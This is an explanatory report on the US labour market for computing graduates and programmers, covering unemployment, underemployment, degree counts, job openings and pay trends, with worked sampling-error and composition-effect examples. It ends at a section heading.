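In the New York Fed's data for 2023, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was 7.5% for computer engineering, 6.1% for computer science and 3% for art history (Ngo, 2025, *US computer engineering grads face double the unemployment rate of art history majors*). In the 2024 data, the rate was 7.8% for computer engineering, the second highest of 73 majors after anthropology (7.9%), and 7.0% for computer science, the fifth highest.

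Computer science graduates should be compared with all recent graduates in the same year, but sources differ on the unemployment rate for that group. For 2024, Techstrong.it, a technology news site, puts the rate across all majors at 4.2%, though Ngo describes the same number as the rate for all adults. The New York Fed's monthly series, which uses a different survey, puts the rate for recent graduates at 4.6% in March 2024 and 5.8% in March 2025. A fair estimate for 2024 is between 4.2% and about 5.2%, which makes the rate for computer science graduates two to three percentage points higher than the rate for all recent graduates.

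Newer figures add little evidence about computing graduates after 2024. In September 2026, Hollingsworth and Forster published a combined unemployment rate of 7.1% for the two subjects, from the Associated Press's own analysis. That lies between the New York Fed's two rates for 2024 and is much closer to the rate for computer science, the larger subject, so it may well be a second calculation from the same survey. The New York Fed last updated its figures by major in February 2026, and they still describe 2024. *College graduate unemployment eases* reports that the Fed's quarterly rate for recent graduates of all subjects has since fallen to 5.2%, the lowest in more than a year but still above the 3.6% of March 2019. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking. They did not separate graduates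 by subject, so it is not yet known how the computing class of 2026 has fared.

### Underemployment and starting pay

Unemployment counts only graduates with no job. The New York Fed also publishes an underemployment rate, the share of employed graduates whose jobs do not typically need a degree. In 2024, fewer than 20% of employed graduates in computer science and computer engineering were underemployed, according to Ngo, compared with 42% of all recent graduates.

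Of every 100 computer science graduates in the labour force, 7 were unemployed and at most 19 of the other 93 were in jobs that did not need a degree, so at least 74 had a job that did. For all recent graduates, with 4.2% unemployed, the same calculation gives 56. Someone who wanted a graduate job would therefore have done better to study computer science than the average subject, even though its unemployment rate was among the highest.

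Pay is consistent with this. Employers surveyed for the class of 2026 expected to pay computer science graduates about $81,535 to start, the highest figure for any bachelor's degree. The blogger Wally Boston ranked the New York Fed's 73 majors in *Earnings, Underemployment, and Unemployment Rates for Recent College Graduates* and found computer science in the top 15 for both early-career and mid-career pay. These figures cover only graduates who found work or whom employers planned to hire.

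High pay may be one reason for the high unemployment. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Business Insider that many computing graduates know technology jobs pay more than most and are willing to wait for one. A philosophy graduate without that prospect may take a shop job in the first month and be counted as underemployed rather than unemployed.

The people who wait are part of a glut only if they would accept a programming job at the going wage. The survey has no question about this, so there is no direct evidence either way.

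### How precise the graduate figures are

After the 2023 figures spread online, the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington policy group that favours more skilled immigration, criticised the chart behind the headlines in *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*. EIG objected mainly to the small sample. Even the American Community Survey reaches few people who are 22 to 27, have left education and studied one particular subject. EIG's 95% confidence interval for the 2023 unemployment rate was 4% to 11% for computer engineering graduates, 2% to 12% for physics graduates and 0% to 13% for public policy graduates.

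The standard formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the rate and n is the number of people in a simple random sample. Take a 7% rate among 1,000 graduates. Then p(1 − p) is 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0081, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 5.4% and 8.6%. Other sample sizes give:

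| People in the sample | Margin on a 7% rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 3.4 points | 3.6% to 10.4% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 4.8% to 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.4% to 8.6% |
| 4,000 | 0.8 points | 6.2% to 7.8% |

EIG's range for computer engineering is about as wide as a simple random sample of 220 people would give. The survey probably reached more people than that, because weighting makes estimates less precise, but the headline rate of 7.5% is about as precise as one based on 16 or 17 unemployed people in a sample of that size.

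Small samples make rankings especially unreliable. If all 73 majors had the same true unemployment rate of 4.2%, and the survey had an effective sample of 220 people in each, the major with the highest measured rate would typically show about 7.4% by chance alone. The rate for philosophy rose from 3.2% in the 2023 data to 5.1% in the 2024 data, which could easily be noise. Such a chart is a poor basis for choosing between philosophy and computer engineering.

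The objection is weaker for computer science, which EIG's article covers in less detail. Universities award several times as many degrees in computer science as in computer engineering, so a sample equivalent to 1,000 people is a cautious guess. That gives a margin of 1.6 points, and even at the low end of that margin, the 7.0% rate for 2024 is just above the 4.2% to 5.2% range for all recent graduates. The computer engineering rate, 7.8% with a margin of about 3.5 points, could by itself be no higher than the average. The changes between 2023 and 2024 don't mean much for either subject. For computer science, the rise from 6.1% to 7.0% is well within the margin of about 2.2 points for a difference between two such samples.

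EIG pooled six computing majors to get a larger sample and found that unemployment among their graduates rose from just under 4% in 2022 to just under 6% in 2023, an increase it called substantial. These figures support the claim that the market for young computing graduates got worse, even though EIG calls the chart misleading in the article's title.

### Which graduates, compared with whom

EIG also argued that the unemployment rate was the wrong measure because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. It preferred the share of all graduates who have a job. In 2023 this was 90% for computing graduates aged 22 to 27, more than a point lower than in 2022 but higher than in any year of the decade before the pandemic. Their unemployment rate was nearly 6%, so only 4% or 5% of them were neither working nor looking for work.

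The weakness of this measure is that it counts any job, including one in a café. Like the New York Fed's figures, it also excludes graduates who went back to university because they could not find work. EIG expected the 2024 figures to be worse because of layoffs at large technology firms. The New York Fed's rate for computer science did rise, but the increase could be due to chance.

Newspapers often compare recent graduates with all workers, which makes graduates of every subject look bad. A New York Fed chart on the economics blog Conversable Economist shows that recent graduates usually had a lower unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole in the 1990s and early 2000s, but have had a higher one since the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute blames this change on weak hiring in nearly all industries, and the change isn't evidence about computing in particular.

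Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, found that the unemployment rate in June 2025 was 4.6% for graduates aged 22 to 27 and 7% for people of that age without degrees. The gap had narrowed since 2006, but mainly because more young people without degrees had stopped looking for work. In the first half of 2025, the share with jobs was 10.7 percentage points higher for graduates than for young people without degrees, almost the same difference as in 2006. The 7.0% unemployment rate for computer science graduates in 2024 is about the same as the rate for young people without degrees. This comparison makes the computer science graduates look worse off than they are, because about a quarter of young people without degrees are outside the labour force and so aren't counted as unemployed.

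Another distortion affects computing more than other subjects. Most graduates are unemployed for a while after they finish, so the rate for ages 22 to 27 depends on what share of the group has just graduated. Suppose the group consists of five graduating classes, and only members of the newest class are ever unemployed, each taking 13 weeks to find a job. If the classes are the same size, the newest is 20% of the group and the unemployment rate is 20% × 13/52 = 5%. Hollingsworth and Forster found that the number of recent computing graduates had tripled in a decade, or grown by about 12% a year. At that pace the newest class is nearly 25% of the group and the rate is a little over 6%, although nobody takes longer to find a job. This composition effect could account for about one of the two or three percentage points by which unemployment in computer science exceeded that in other subjects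 in 2024. Falling enrolment should eventually reverse the effect, so the rate for computing graduates may improve slightly even if hiring does not.

### The size of the excess

In 2024, roughly 7,000 to 11,000 more recent computing graduates were unemployed than if their unemployment rate had matched that of their contemporaries in other subjects. This is two to three per cent of Hollingsworth and Forster's 362,000 recent graduates, and growth in class sizes may explain a third or more of the difference. The 2024 data would therefore support the claim that beginners in computing were finding it harder than most graduates to get a first job, but not the claim that the country had hundreds of thousands of surplus programmers. Even 11,000 is less than 0.5% of the 2.3 million people who work as software developers or whose last job was in that occupation.

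But the glut could be larger than 11,000, because that figure leaves out people who wanted to be programmers and took other jobs instead. Some of them are among the computing graduates, up to a fifth of those employed, whose jobs did not need a degree, and others found graduate work in a different field. Unemployment figures do not distinguish a computing graduate who chose to sell insurance from one who took the job after 300 rejected applications.

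## Computing graduates who work in other fields

Critics of the employers have long pointed to graduates who work outside their field. They argue that the country cannot be short of people with technical degrees, because colleges produce more of them than there are technical jobs. Hal Salzman, a professor of public policy at Rutgers University, made this case in *What Shortages?* (2013), an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*. By his count, American colleges supplied 500,000 graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) for about 180,000 openings. In *Is There a STEM Worker Shortage?*, Camarota and Zeigler (2014) counted the whole workforce instead of one year's graduates and also found more than twice as many people with technical degrees as technical jobs. They work for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration.

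Employers have done similar calculations and reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a Microsoft report that Brad Smith presented at Brookings in 2012 projected 120,000 openings a year in computing jobs that need a degree, and only about 40,000 new computer science graduates a year to fill them. Both calculations were about right for what they counted, and their conclusions differ because they counted different graduates and different jobs.

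### Counting degrees and openings

The number of people earning a bachelor's degree in computing rose from 51,696 in 2013–14 to 112,720 in 2022–23, according to *Computer Science Has Highest Increase in Bachelor's Earners* by the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects student records from nearly every American college. The number has probably risen since. At 83 university departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, computer science degrees rose by 12.8% in 2025 to a record 32,266.

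At the same departments, the number of new computer science majors has already started to fall, from a peak of 23,712 in 2024 to 20,664 in 2025, which was still 19% more than in 2020. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* reports that computing enrolment fell nationally at every level in autumn 2025, with the largest fall, 14.0%, among graduate students. Preliminary figures for autumn 2026 in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) show further falls of 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Together, the figures imply that graduate enrolment has fallen by more than a fifth in two years.

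A National Student Clearinghouse researcher told Michigan Public (2026) that the rise of AI was one influence on the fall in computer science enrolment, along with a drop in foreign students, whose visas the federal government had limited or delayed. Some students have moved to data-focused programmes, according to the Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*. Many of them will presumably apply for the same jobs as computer science graduates, so the supply of beginners may fall by less than computer science enrolment. The fall will also be delayed, because students who chose the subject at the 2024 peak will mostly graduate in 2027 or 2028.

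Both sides usually take their figures for openings from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its *Computer and Information Technology Occupations* page projects 317,700 openings a year in computing occupations from 2024 to 2034, down from 356,700 a year in its projections for 2023 to 2033. In its newer *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau projects that jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, which include computer systems design, will grow by 8.6% by 2035, against 3.5% for all jobs. The projected openings are new jobs and replacements for people who leave an occupation for good, not current vacancies. People who switch from other occupations will fill some of them.

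The ratio between computing graduates and job openings varies widely with how the field is defined. *Guestworkers in the high-skill U.S. labor market* (2013), by Salzman, Daniel Kuehn and Lindsay Lowell for the Economic Policy Institute, found that only 24% of computing workers had a bachelor's degree or higher in computer science or mathematics. The last row of the table assumes that computing graduates will fill the same share of future openings.

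| Field and date | Graduates a year | Openings a year | Graduates per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical fields, about 2013 (Salzman) | 500,000 | 180,000 | 2.78 |
| Computing jobs that need a degree, 2010–20 (Microsoft) | 40,000 | 120,000 | 0.33 |
| All computing jobs, 2022–23 graduates and 2024–34 openings | 112,720 | 317,700 | 0.35 |
| The same, if computing graduates get 24% of openings | 112,720 | 76,000 | 1.48 |

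The last two rows use the same data, yet one suggests a large shortage and the other a large surplus. Computing graduates would need to fill about 35% of all computing openings for each of them to get one. They might do so, since employers can choose them over other applicants. But many openings are in jobs such as technical support, which often don't require a degree, and people with master's degrees in computing will compete for the better jobs.

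The ratio for all technical fields is a poor guide to computing, because computing has a much larger share of the jobs than of the degrees. Computing workers made up 57.6% of the country's scientists and engineers in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Workforce* (2017), but bachelor's degrees in computing equalled about a tenth of Salzman's 500,000 graduates. In *Why computer occupations are behind strong STEM employment growth*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the country to add 797,800 technical jobs between 2019 and 2029, including 531,200 in computing and 16,600 for life scientists.

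Salzman also found that the computing industry hired only about two-thirds of each year's bachelor's graduates in computer science. With some 50,000 graduates a year, about 17,000 went elsewhere, or roughly 5% of the 320,000 by which technical graduates exceeded openings. Computing should therefore be counted separately from engineering and the other sciences in these ratios. The case for a surplus in computing is much weaker than "two graduates for every job" suggests.

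### Better offers or no offers

Even the two-thirds figure measures hires rather than demand. If computing employers wanted every computer science graduate but a third of the graduates preferred to work in banking, those employers would hire only two-thirds of the class and be short of staff. A glut could produce the same figure, so telling the two apart requires knowing why the other third went into other fields.

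Salzman and colleagues used a 2009 government survey of people who had graduated a year earlier to examine why some worked outside their field. Among computer science graduates working outside computing, 53% said they had found better opportunities elsewhere and 32% said they could not find a computing job. About a third of engineers who had left their field gave each reason.

The Economic Policy Institute report treats both answers as signs of ample supply, because all these people were trained and employers could have had them. That is reasonable if supply means people able to do the work. But a shortage, as economists use the term, depends on how many people are willing to do the work at the going wage, and those who left for a better offer were not. Their leaving is compatible with a shortage, though one that employers could reduce by offering more. Only the people who found no computing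 job are evidence of a glut. About a third of employed computer science graduates worked outside computing, so the survey implies that about 18% of all employed computer science graduates left for something better and about 11% left because they could not find a computing job.

Salzman would reply that employers should then have raised their offers. Petroleum companies increased pay for new graduates by 40% over five years, and the number of petroleum engineering graduates more than doubled. So students respond to pay, but only after a few years.

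The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that supported nearly doubling the number of H-1B visas, published a point-by-point rebuttal in 2013. Its main objection was that the critics had no baseline for comparison, since many graduates in every subject work outside it. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, repeated this objection in the foundation's *The STEM Crisis is Real*. Among computer science graduates, employed or unemployed, 73% had a job related to their degree, compared with 61% of all graduates. In computer science, 5.4% of graduates said that no job in their field was available, compared with more than 8% of all graduates.

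Atkinson's 5.4% is about half the 11% that Salzman's figures imply, probably in large part because they define leaving the field differently. Salzman and colleagues went by occupation, while Atkinson's figures seem to rest on whether graduates thought their job was related to their degree. A computing graduate who sells software could therefore count as having left under Salzman's definition but not under Atkinson's. By either measure, most computing graduates were working in or near their field. The 2009 survey also took place during a severe recession, when more of them than usual would have failed to find computing jobs.

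Atkinson's baseline is easy to beat, since few people study history expecting to become historians. Salzman and colleagues instead compared computing with other professional degrees, and found that about 90% of nursing graduates became nurses. That baseline is too demanding, because nurses need a licence, which keeps out people with other degrees, and a nursing degree is less useful in a bank than a computing degree. The share of computing graduates who work in their field falls between the shares for history and nursing, but neither comparison measures how many graduates the country needs.

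A technical degree can be worth having for the person who earns it even if there is no shortage of people who hold one. Some defenders of technical education say that the number who leave the field doesn't matter because the training is useful anywhere. The *Washington Post* took this view in an editorial, pointing out that even farmers depend on genetic modification. The Economic Policy Institute replied in *Can We Have Too Many STEM Workers?* that truck drivers depend on civil engineering but don't need engineering degrees. The *Post*'s view has some support, since Lowell found that students who began with an interest in technical subjects and then went into other occupations ended up in better-paid fields.

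A surplus also does not settle what immigration policy should be. Kuehn, who supports liberal immigration, wrote on the blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things that cutting visas for foreign workers was only one of at least two conclusions readers could draw from the report.

### Developers without computing degrees

People also move into computing from other subjects or without a degree. In the 2013 figures, 36% of computing workers had no four-year degree, and nearly a third of the graduates who entered computing jobs had not studied a technical subject. Counting only computing degrees therefore understates the supply of computing workers, which is the main flaw in Microsoft's comparison of 120,000 openings with 40,000 graduates.

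According to the Economic Policy Institute, the Commerce Department made the same mistake in 1997, when it cited the small number of computer science graduates as evidence of a shortage. Congress's audit office criticised the method the next year, noting that only about 25% of people in computing jobs in 1993 had degrees in the subject.

Atkinson, by contrast, argues that employers hire people from other subjects because there is a shortage of computing graduates. If that were the main reason, the share of computing jobs held by people from other subjects should rise in booms and fall in slumps. But people with computing degrees held about a quarter of computing jobs both in 1993, before the internet boom, and two decades later, after the boom, a crash and a recession. The two figures come from different surveys, and the later one includes mathematics degrees, so a modest change could have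 gone unnoticed. Still, hiring from other subjects seems to be normal in this occupation.

Even after a decade in which computing degrees more than doubled, the United States has too few computing graduates to fill half of its computing jobs. About 2.58 million people in the American workforce had degrees in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to Data USA, a site that presents government statistics. If all of them had computing jobs, they would fill about 43% of the roughly six million such jobs.

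This openness hurts computing graduates when hiring is weak. They compete with physicists, self-taught programmers and people who have retrained, so a low ratio of computing graduates to openings doesn't guarantee them a job. The openness matters less for computer research scientists, who typically need at least a master's degree.

### Shortages and surpluses by sector

*STEM crisis or STEM surplus?* (Xue and Larson, 2015) examines one kind of job at a time instead of relying on national totals. It compares the job market to a taxi rank, where taxis sometimes queue for passengers, as jobs wait for workers in a shortage, and passengers sometimes queue for taxis, as workers wait for jobs in a surplus. Both queues can form in one city on the same evening. Xue and Larson used the comparison only to organise the evidence because they lacked the data to build a working model from it. They reviewed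 published studies, official statistics and newspaper reports, and interviewed 18 recruiters, so their findings are better for identifying where shortages and surpluses occur than for measuring their size.

In universities they found no shortage in any subject. They calculated how many new doctorates an average professor would produce over a career:

R = 20 × (doctorates awarded in a year ÷ professors in post)

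The 20 is the assumed length of a career in years. If R is 1, each professor trains one replacement. R was 3.4 for computing, so if the number of posts stayed the same, only about 29% of new PhDs could expect to become professors. For engineering, R was 6.9 and the share was about 14%. Assuming a 30-year career would raise R for computing to 5.1 and lower the odds. But the number of computing professors was growing, unlike in most subjects, and many people with computing PhDs want to work in industry.

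Xue and Larson found no general shortage in government and defence work, but employers struggled to hire systems engineers, cybersecurity specialists and some people with doctorates, mainly because these jobs required American citizenship. Pay was also an obstacle at one government research institute, which said its budget rules kept salaries below those of private firms.

Private companies were looking hardest for software developers, data scientists and petroleum engineers, mostly with bachelor's or master's degrees. Some firms hiring experienced mobile app developers did not care whether applicants had a relevant degree. There were too many people with doctorates in biomedicine, chemistry and physics. One recruiter received applications for software jobs from chemical engineers.

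Xue and Larson's findings on software developers are now the most out of date. They relied on figures from 2010 to 2013, when developers' unemployment rate fell from 4% to 2.2% and advertisements for developers more than doubled in a year. By 2025 the rate was back up to 3.3%, and the yearly number of computing graduates had more than doubled since the period they studied. They also sorted jobs by degree and sector and paid little attention to experience, which now divides the market more sharply than either. The citizenship problem they described has probably changed less. Of the 2,595 people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2024, only 37.1% were citizens or permanent residents, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*.

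## Pay as a sign of shortage or glut

Counts of degrees and job openings leave out wages, so we can't tell from them whether employers are short of people or only unwilling to pay for them. Critics of the employers' case therefore put most weight on pay. They argue that if programmers were scarce, employers would bid against each other and programmers' pay would rise faster than other people's. They say this has not happened and conclude that programmers are not scarce.

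The left-leaning think tank CEPR makes this argument in *Is There a Shortage of Workers in STEM Fields?*, as does the Center for Immigration Studies, on the right, in *New Wage Data Show No STEM Worker 'Shortage'*. Hira calls wage growth "the most direct measure" of a mismatch between supply and demand. Following a 2001 National Academies study, Hira says the right comparison is with jobs that need similar education and effort, which for software means other graduate jobs rather than all jobs.

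### Whether scarcity must raise pay

A lasting shortage should push pay up unless something holds it back, and ITIF thinks foreign competition does. If American firms raise programmers' pay too far, they lose business to firms in cheaper countries or send the work to India themselves. Nursing and truck driving don't face this limit, so ITIF would expect a shortage to raise pay more in those jobs than in programming.

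Firms' ability to move work abroad may well explain why pay has been flat, but it weakens the claim of a shortage. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms have 10,000 unfilled programming jobs at $100,000. When pay reaches $102,000, they move 8,000 of the jobs to India, and 2,000 more programmers apply and fill the rest. The shortage is over and pay has risen by only 2%. Americans may regret losing the 8,000 jobs, but that is a concern about where firms locate work rather than about a shortage, and training more programmers would keep those jobs in the US only if the programmers accepted lower pay.

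### The official record

The longest official record of pay comes from the monthly household survey, which asks what people usually earn. *Employed full time*, a set of series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives the median weekly pay of full-time workers in computing and mathematical occupations, which rose from $938 in 2000 to $2,015 in 2025. The table shows how much pay rose from various starting years to 2025, after adjusting for inflation with the annual averages in the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026).

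| Starting year | Computing and mathematical jobs | Graduates aged 25 and over | All full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14.9% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 2012 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| 2019 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

How computing pay has grown relative to other graduates' pay depends on the starting year. It has grown more than three times as fast since 2000, at the same rate since 2012, and more slowly since 2023. Moving the start by a single year can change the result a great deal. In FRED's series for software developers alone, median pay jumped from $1,081 a week in 2000 to $1,220 in 2001, so developers' real pay rose by 18% from 2000 to 2019 but by 7.5% from 2001 to 2019.

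Information technology salaries rose 22% between 1998 and 2002, according to the Economic Policy Institute, while graduates' median pay rose 15% in FRED data. Students responded much as textbooks predict, and the number of computer science graduates doubled between 1998 and 2004.

Computing workers earned 5% more than the median graduate in 2000 and 13% more in 2004, although many programmers lost their jobs in between. A test based on pay alone would indicate a worsening shortage during a slump. Part of the rise may have come from layoffs of lower-paid staff, which would have raised the median pay of those who remained.

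Developers' real pay rose by only 4.3% between 2010 and 2019, despite a long hiring boom, compared with 4.7% for all full-time workers and 1.9% for graduates. Programmers' pay, in FRED's separate series, rose by 11%, partly because it had dipped in 2010. ITIF argued in 2013 that developers' pay was growing while programmers' pay was falling. These data support the claim about developers, but they show that programmers' pay rose slightly faster than prices between 2002 and 2012.

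Between 2019 and 2022, when advertisements for software engineers nearly doubled, real pay in computing fell by 1.0%. Inflation was high, and other graduates' real pay fell by 1.3%. Since 2011, computing workers have earned 13% to 18% more than the median graduate, both in the strong market of 2022 and in the weak one of 2025. This premium fell from 17.5% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and then rose to 15.8%, but these changes are probably sampling noise.

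Developers' pay has risen more slowly than prices in recent years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. Their median salary was $127,260 in May 2022 and $135,980 in May 2025, according to the bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. That is a rise of 6.9%, while prices rose by about 10%. In 2025 the median was $100,390 for programmers and $50,980 for all jobs.

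The employer survey is a poor tool for spotting a turn in the market. *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that each year's estimate pools responses from three years, and that the Bureau adjusts the older wages to bring them up to date. *OES Wages Defined*, a guide to the survey, lists comparisons over time among the survey's limitations. The household survey suggests that computing pay has slightly outpaced prices since 2022, while the employer survey suggests that developers' pay has lagged prices. Neither suggests that the typical developer's pay has risen faster than that of other graduates.

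### How critics read flat pay

Hira found in the household survey that real pay in computing and mathematical jobs fell by 0.4% from 2016 to 2021. It also fell for software developers, while it rose by 1.2% for accountants and 3.3% for lawyers. Hira adds that firms facing actual shortages would spend heavily on training.

The 0.4% fall depends on how inflation is measured. The survey's figures show it if inflation is measured from December 2016 to December 2021, when prices were climbing fast. With average prices for each year, which suit annual pay data better, the same earnings rose by 1.9%. Hira also found that computing pay lagged behind pay for all workers, and before inflation it did rise by only 15%, compared with 20% for all workers. But most of that gap opened in 2020, when the median for all workers in FRED rose by 7%, largely because many low-paid people lost their jobs. Between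 2016 and 2019 the gap was less than one percentage point. Computing pay kept pace with other graduates' pay over the five years, and Hira's own standard calls for that comparison.

So the second premise of the critics' argument is roughly right from about 2012 onwards, though pay is better described as level with other graduates' than as falling. The Economic Policy Institute makes a similar point about earlier years. From the 1990s to about 2004, computing pay rose when unemployment was low and slowed when it was high, but in the recovery that followed, unemployment fell and pay growth did not pick up. The institute attributes this to the arrival of temporary foreign workers. If it is right, pay stayed flat because employers had found enough people, and there was no shortage in the economist's sense, even if there would have been one without the visas.

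The steadiness of the premium should worry both sides, though. It hardly moved between 2022 and 2025, so either there wasn't much of a shortage or a glut in either year, or the premium doesn't reflect them. Defenders of the employers' case give several reasons to suspect that it doesn't.

### Shares and bonuses

The employer survey leaves out shares, profit-sharing payments and most bonuses, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) Pay Terms*. Official pay figures could therefore stay flat even when technology firms are competing fiercely for engineers with share awards.

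Another official source, a census of employers' quarterly wage reports, does count bonuses and the gains from exercising stock options. The Bureau of Economic Analysis warns that such payments are volatile. According to the Economic Policy Institute, average earnings at software publishers spiked in 2000, mostly because staff cashed in options during the boom.

Such a spike is weak evidence of scarcity, because earnings that include shares partly track the stock market. If a firm hires an engineer with $200,000 of shares spread over four years, the engineer is due $50,000 of shares a year. If the share price then doubles, the engineer receives $100,000 a year, even though the firm has not raised its offer to anyone.

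Leaving out shares also matters less for a median than for an average. If the people who get large share awards already earn above-median salaries, adding the shares would not change the median. Software publishers, where such awards are common, employ only about 10% of developers, while computer systems design firms employ 29% and banks and insurers 11%. Leaving out share pay could therefore hide intense competition for engineers at a few rich companies, but probably not a national shortage of developers.

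### Beginners in the average

The senior fellow at the National Foundation for American Policy who replied to Hira in Issues in Science and Technology objected that fast-growing occupations take in people with less training and experience. This composition effect often lowers their average pay even when demand is strong.

Suppose a company has 80 experienced developers earning $150,000 each and 20 beginners earning $90,000 each, for an average salary of $138,000. The next year business is good, and the company gives everyone a 5% raise and hires 50 more beginners at the new beginners' rate of $94,500. It now has 80 people earning $157,500 and 70 earning $94,500. The average salary has fallen by 7% to $128,100, even though all the original employees earn more than they did a year ago.

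If business turns bad instead, the company might cut everyone's pay by 2% and lay off 15 beginners. The remaining 80 people on $147,000 and five on $88,200 would earn about $143,500 on average, 4% more than before. A reader who saw only the averages would think the company was short of staff, when it was actually cutting jobs. Medians can mislead in the same way when pay is spread more evenly than in this example.

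The actual shift has been smaller. Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026) uses data from more than 9,000 companies that buy Pave's pay services. The share of software engineers in the two most junior grades fell from 22.9% in late 2023 to 16.7% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share in two senior grades rose from 9.1% to 11.6%. If juniors earned $114,000, seniors $173,000 and everyone else an amount halfway between, this shift would raise average pay by 1.8% without anyone getting a raise. Developers' pay barely kept up with prices over those two years, so correcting for the shift makes the recent record look weaker.

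In the 2010s the effect probably lowered average pay instead, because firms were hiring growing classes of new graduates. An effect of the same size would have hidden about two points of pay growth. Adding two points to the 4.5% real rise in computing pay between 2010 and 2019 gives about 6.5%, modestly more than the 4.7% for all workers. The objection is sound, but even with this adjustment, computing pay rose much less steeply than it should have in a severe shortage.

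The employer survey also shows that the bottom of developers' pay range rose fastest. The tenth percentile, the salary that nine in ten developers exceed, rose 16% between 2022 and 2025, from $71,280 to $82,460, compared with 6.9% for the median and 8% for the ninetieth percentile. This could mean that firms paid beginners more, or that they employed fewer low-paid beginners.

### High pay and flat pay

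The fellow also asked whether a fall in the average pay of industrial geoscientists with PhDs, then $184,000, would mean that nobody wanted their skills. It would not, because employers may value a skill highly and still find all the people they want at the current salary. American cardiologists earn an average of $454,940, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but whether the country is short of them depends on whether hospitals can fill posts at that salary.

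Developers' median pay of $135,980, nearly three times the median for all jobs, likewise shows that employers value the work and that few people can or will do it for less. A long degree, aptitude and expensive cities all raise pay even when supply matches demand. Some of the premium may also compensate for skills going out of date. In the same exchange, the president of the Burning Glass Institute cited research by the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray in which graduates in applied sciences earned 44% more than graduates in non-technical subjects at the start of their careers but only 14% more ten years later.

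High pay can even coexist with a glut, because pay is slow to fall. Developers' median pay was the same in 2002 as in 2001, although the technology industry had been laying people off. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds a similar pattern in monthly records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll processor ADP. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen well behind in the occupations where AI can do most of the tasks, including software development. Base pay had not fallen to match, and employers had adjusted by hiring fewer people.

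For the same reason, flat pay doesn't prove there is a glut. Pay also stays flat when supply and demand grow together. If employers want 60,000 more developers each year and 60,000 more qualified people become available, employers have no reason to raise or cut pay. Something like this seems to have happened in the 2010s, when the number of computing graduates doubled and most of them found graduate jobs. Employers with monopsony power can also keep pay flat. Falling real pay combined with rising unemployment would be good evidence of a glut. The critics' evidence counts against a large, lasting, general shortage, but it is weak support for the claim that the country has too many programmers.

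### Senior and junior pay since 2022

A median for all developers can also hide a widening pay gap between senior and entry-level developers. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a study in which the Burning Glass Institute and the charity Girls Who Code analysed tens of millions of job advertisements. Median advertised pay for senior developers rose from $137,000 in early 2022 to $173,000 in early 2026, or 26%. For entry-level developers it rose from about $95,000 to $114,000, or 20%, after peaking at around $118,000 in late 2025. Prices rose by about 14% over the same period.

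Advertised pay for both groups therefore rose faster than inflation, but the official medians do not show this. One likely reason is that the advertised figures cover only jobs with a published salary. California and Washington, where technology firms pay well, began to require salary ranges in advertisements in January 2023, so the later figures probably include more jobs from expensive places. That would overstate pay growth for both groups, and the difference between their growth rates is more reliable than either rate alone. Senior developers' advertised pay was 44% above beginners' in 2022 and 52% above in 2026.

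Payscale, which sells pay data, put annual pay growth in the technology industry at 6.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the fastest of any industry, according to CIO Dive (2026). Its chief compensation strategist said that premiums for some specialised jobs were driving up the average. Payscale and Pave take their figures from their own customers or databases, and both firms do better when employers worry about falling behind the market. Their figures are therefore weaker evidence than the official surveys, though more recent.

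A third source, with less commercial interest in the question, is Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It found that average weekly pay in computer systems design had risen by 16.7% since the autumn of 2022, against 7.5% nationally, while the industry's employment fell by 5%. Losing low-paid beginners raises the average, but this can explain only part of the difference. If all the lost jobs had paid 60% of the average, losing them would have raised it by about 2%, and the industry's pay growth was nine points above the national figure. The average also includes the pay of the industry's managers and salespeople.

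Davis then compared 205 occupations by the extra pay that experienced workers get over newcomers, which is 40% in the typical occupation. Greater exposure to AI went with slightly faster pay growth where this premium was very high and slightly slower growth where there was none. The differences were only two or three tenths of a percentage point, so they are weak evidence at most.

Employers have been hiring fewer beginners even as the pay gap between beginners and experienced developers has widened. This suggests that experienced developers are scarce and that beginners are a poor substitute for them, at least for now. The pay data fit a shortage of experienced developers much better than a shortage of programmers in general.

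## Unfilled jobs and employers' complaints

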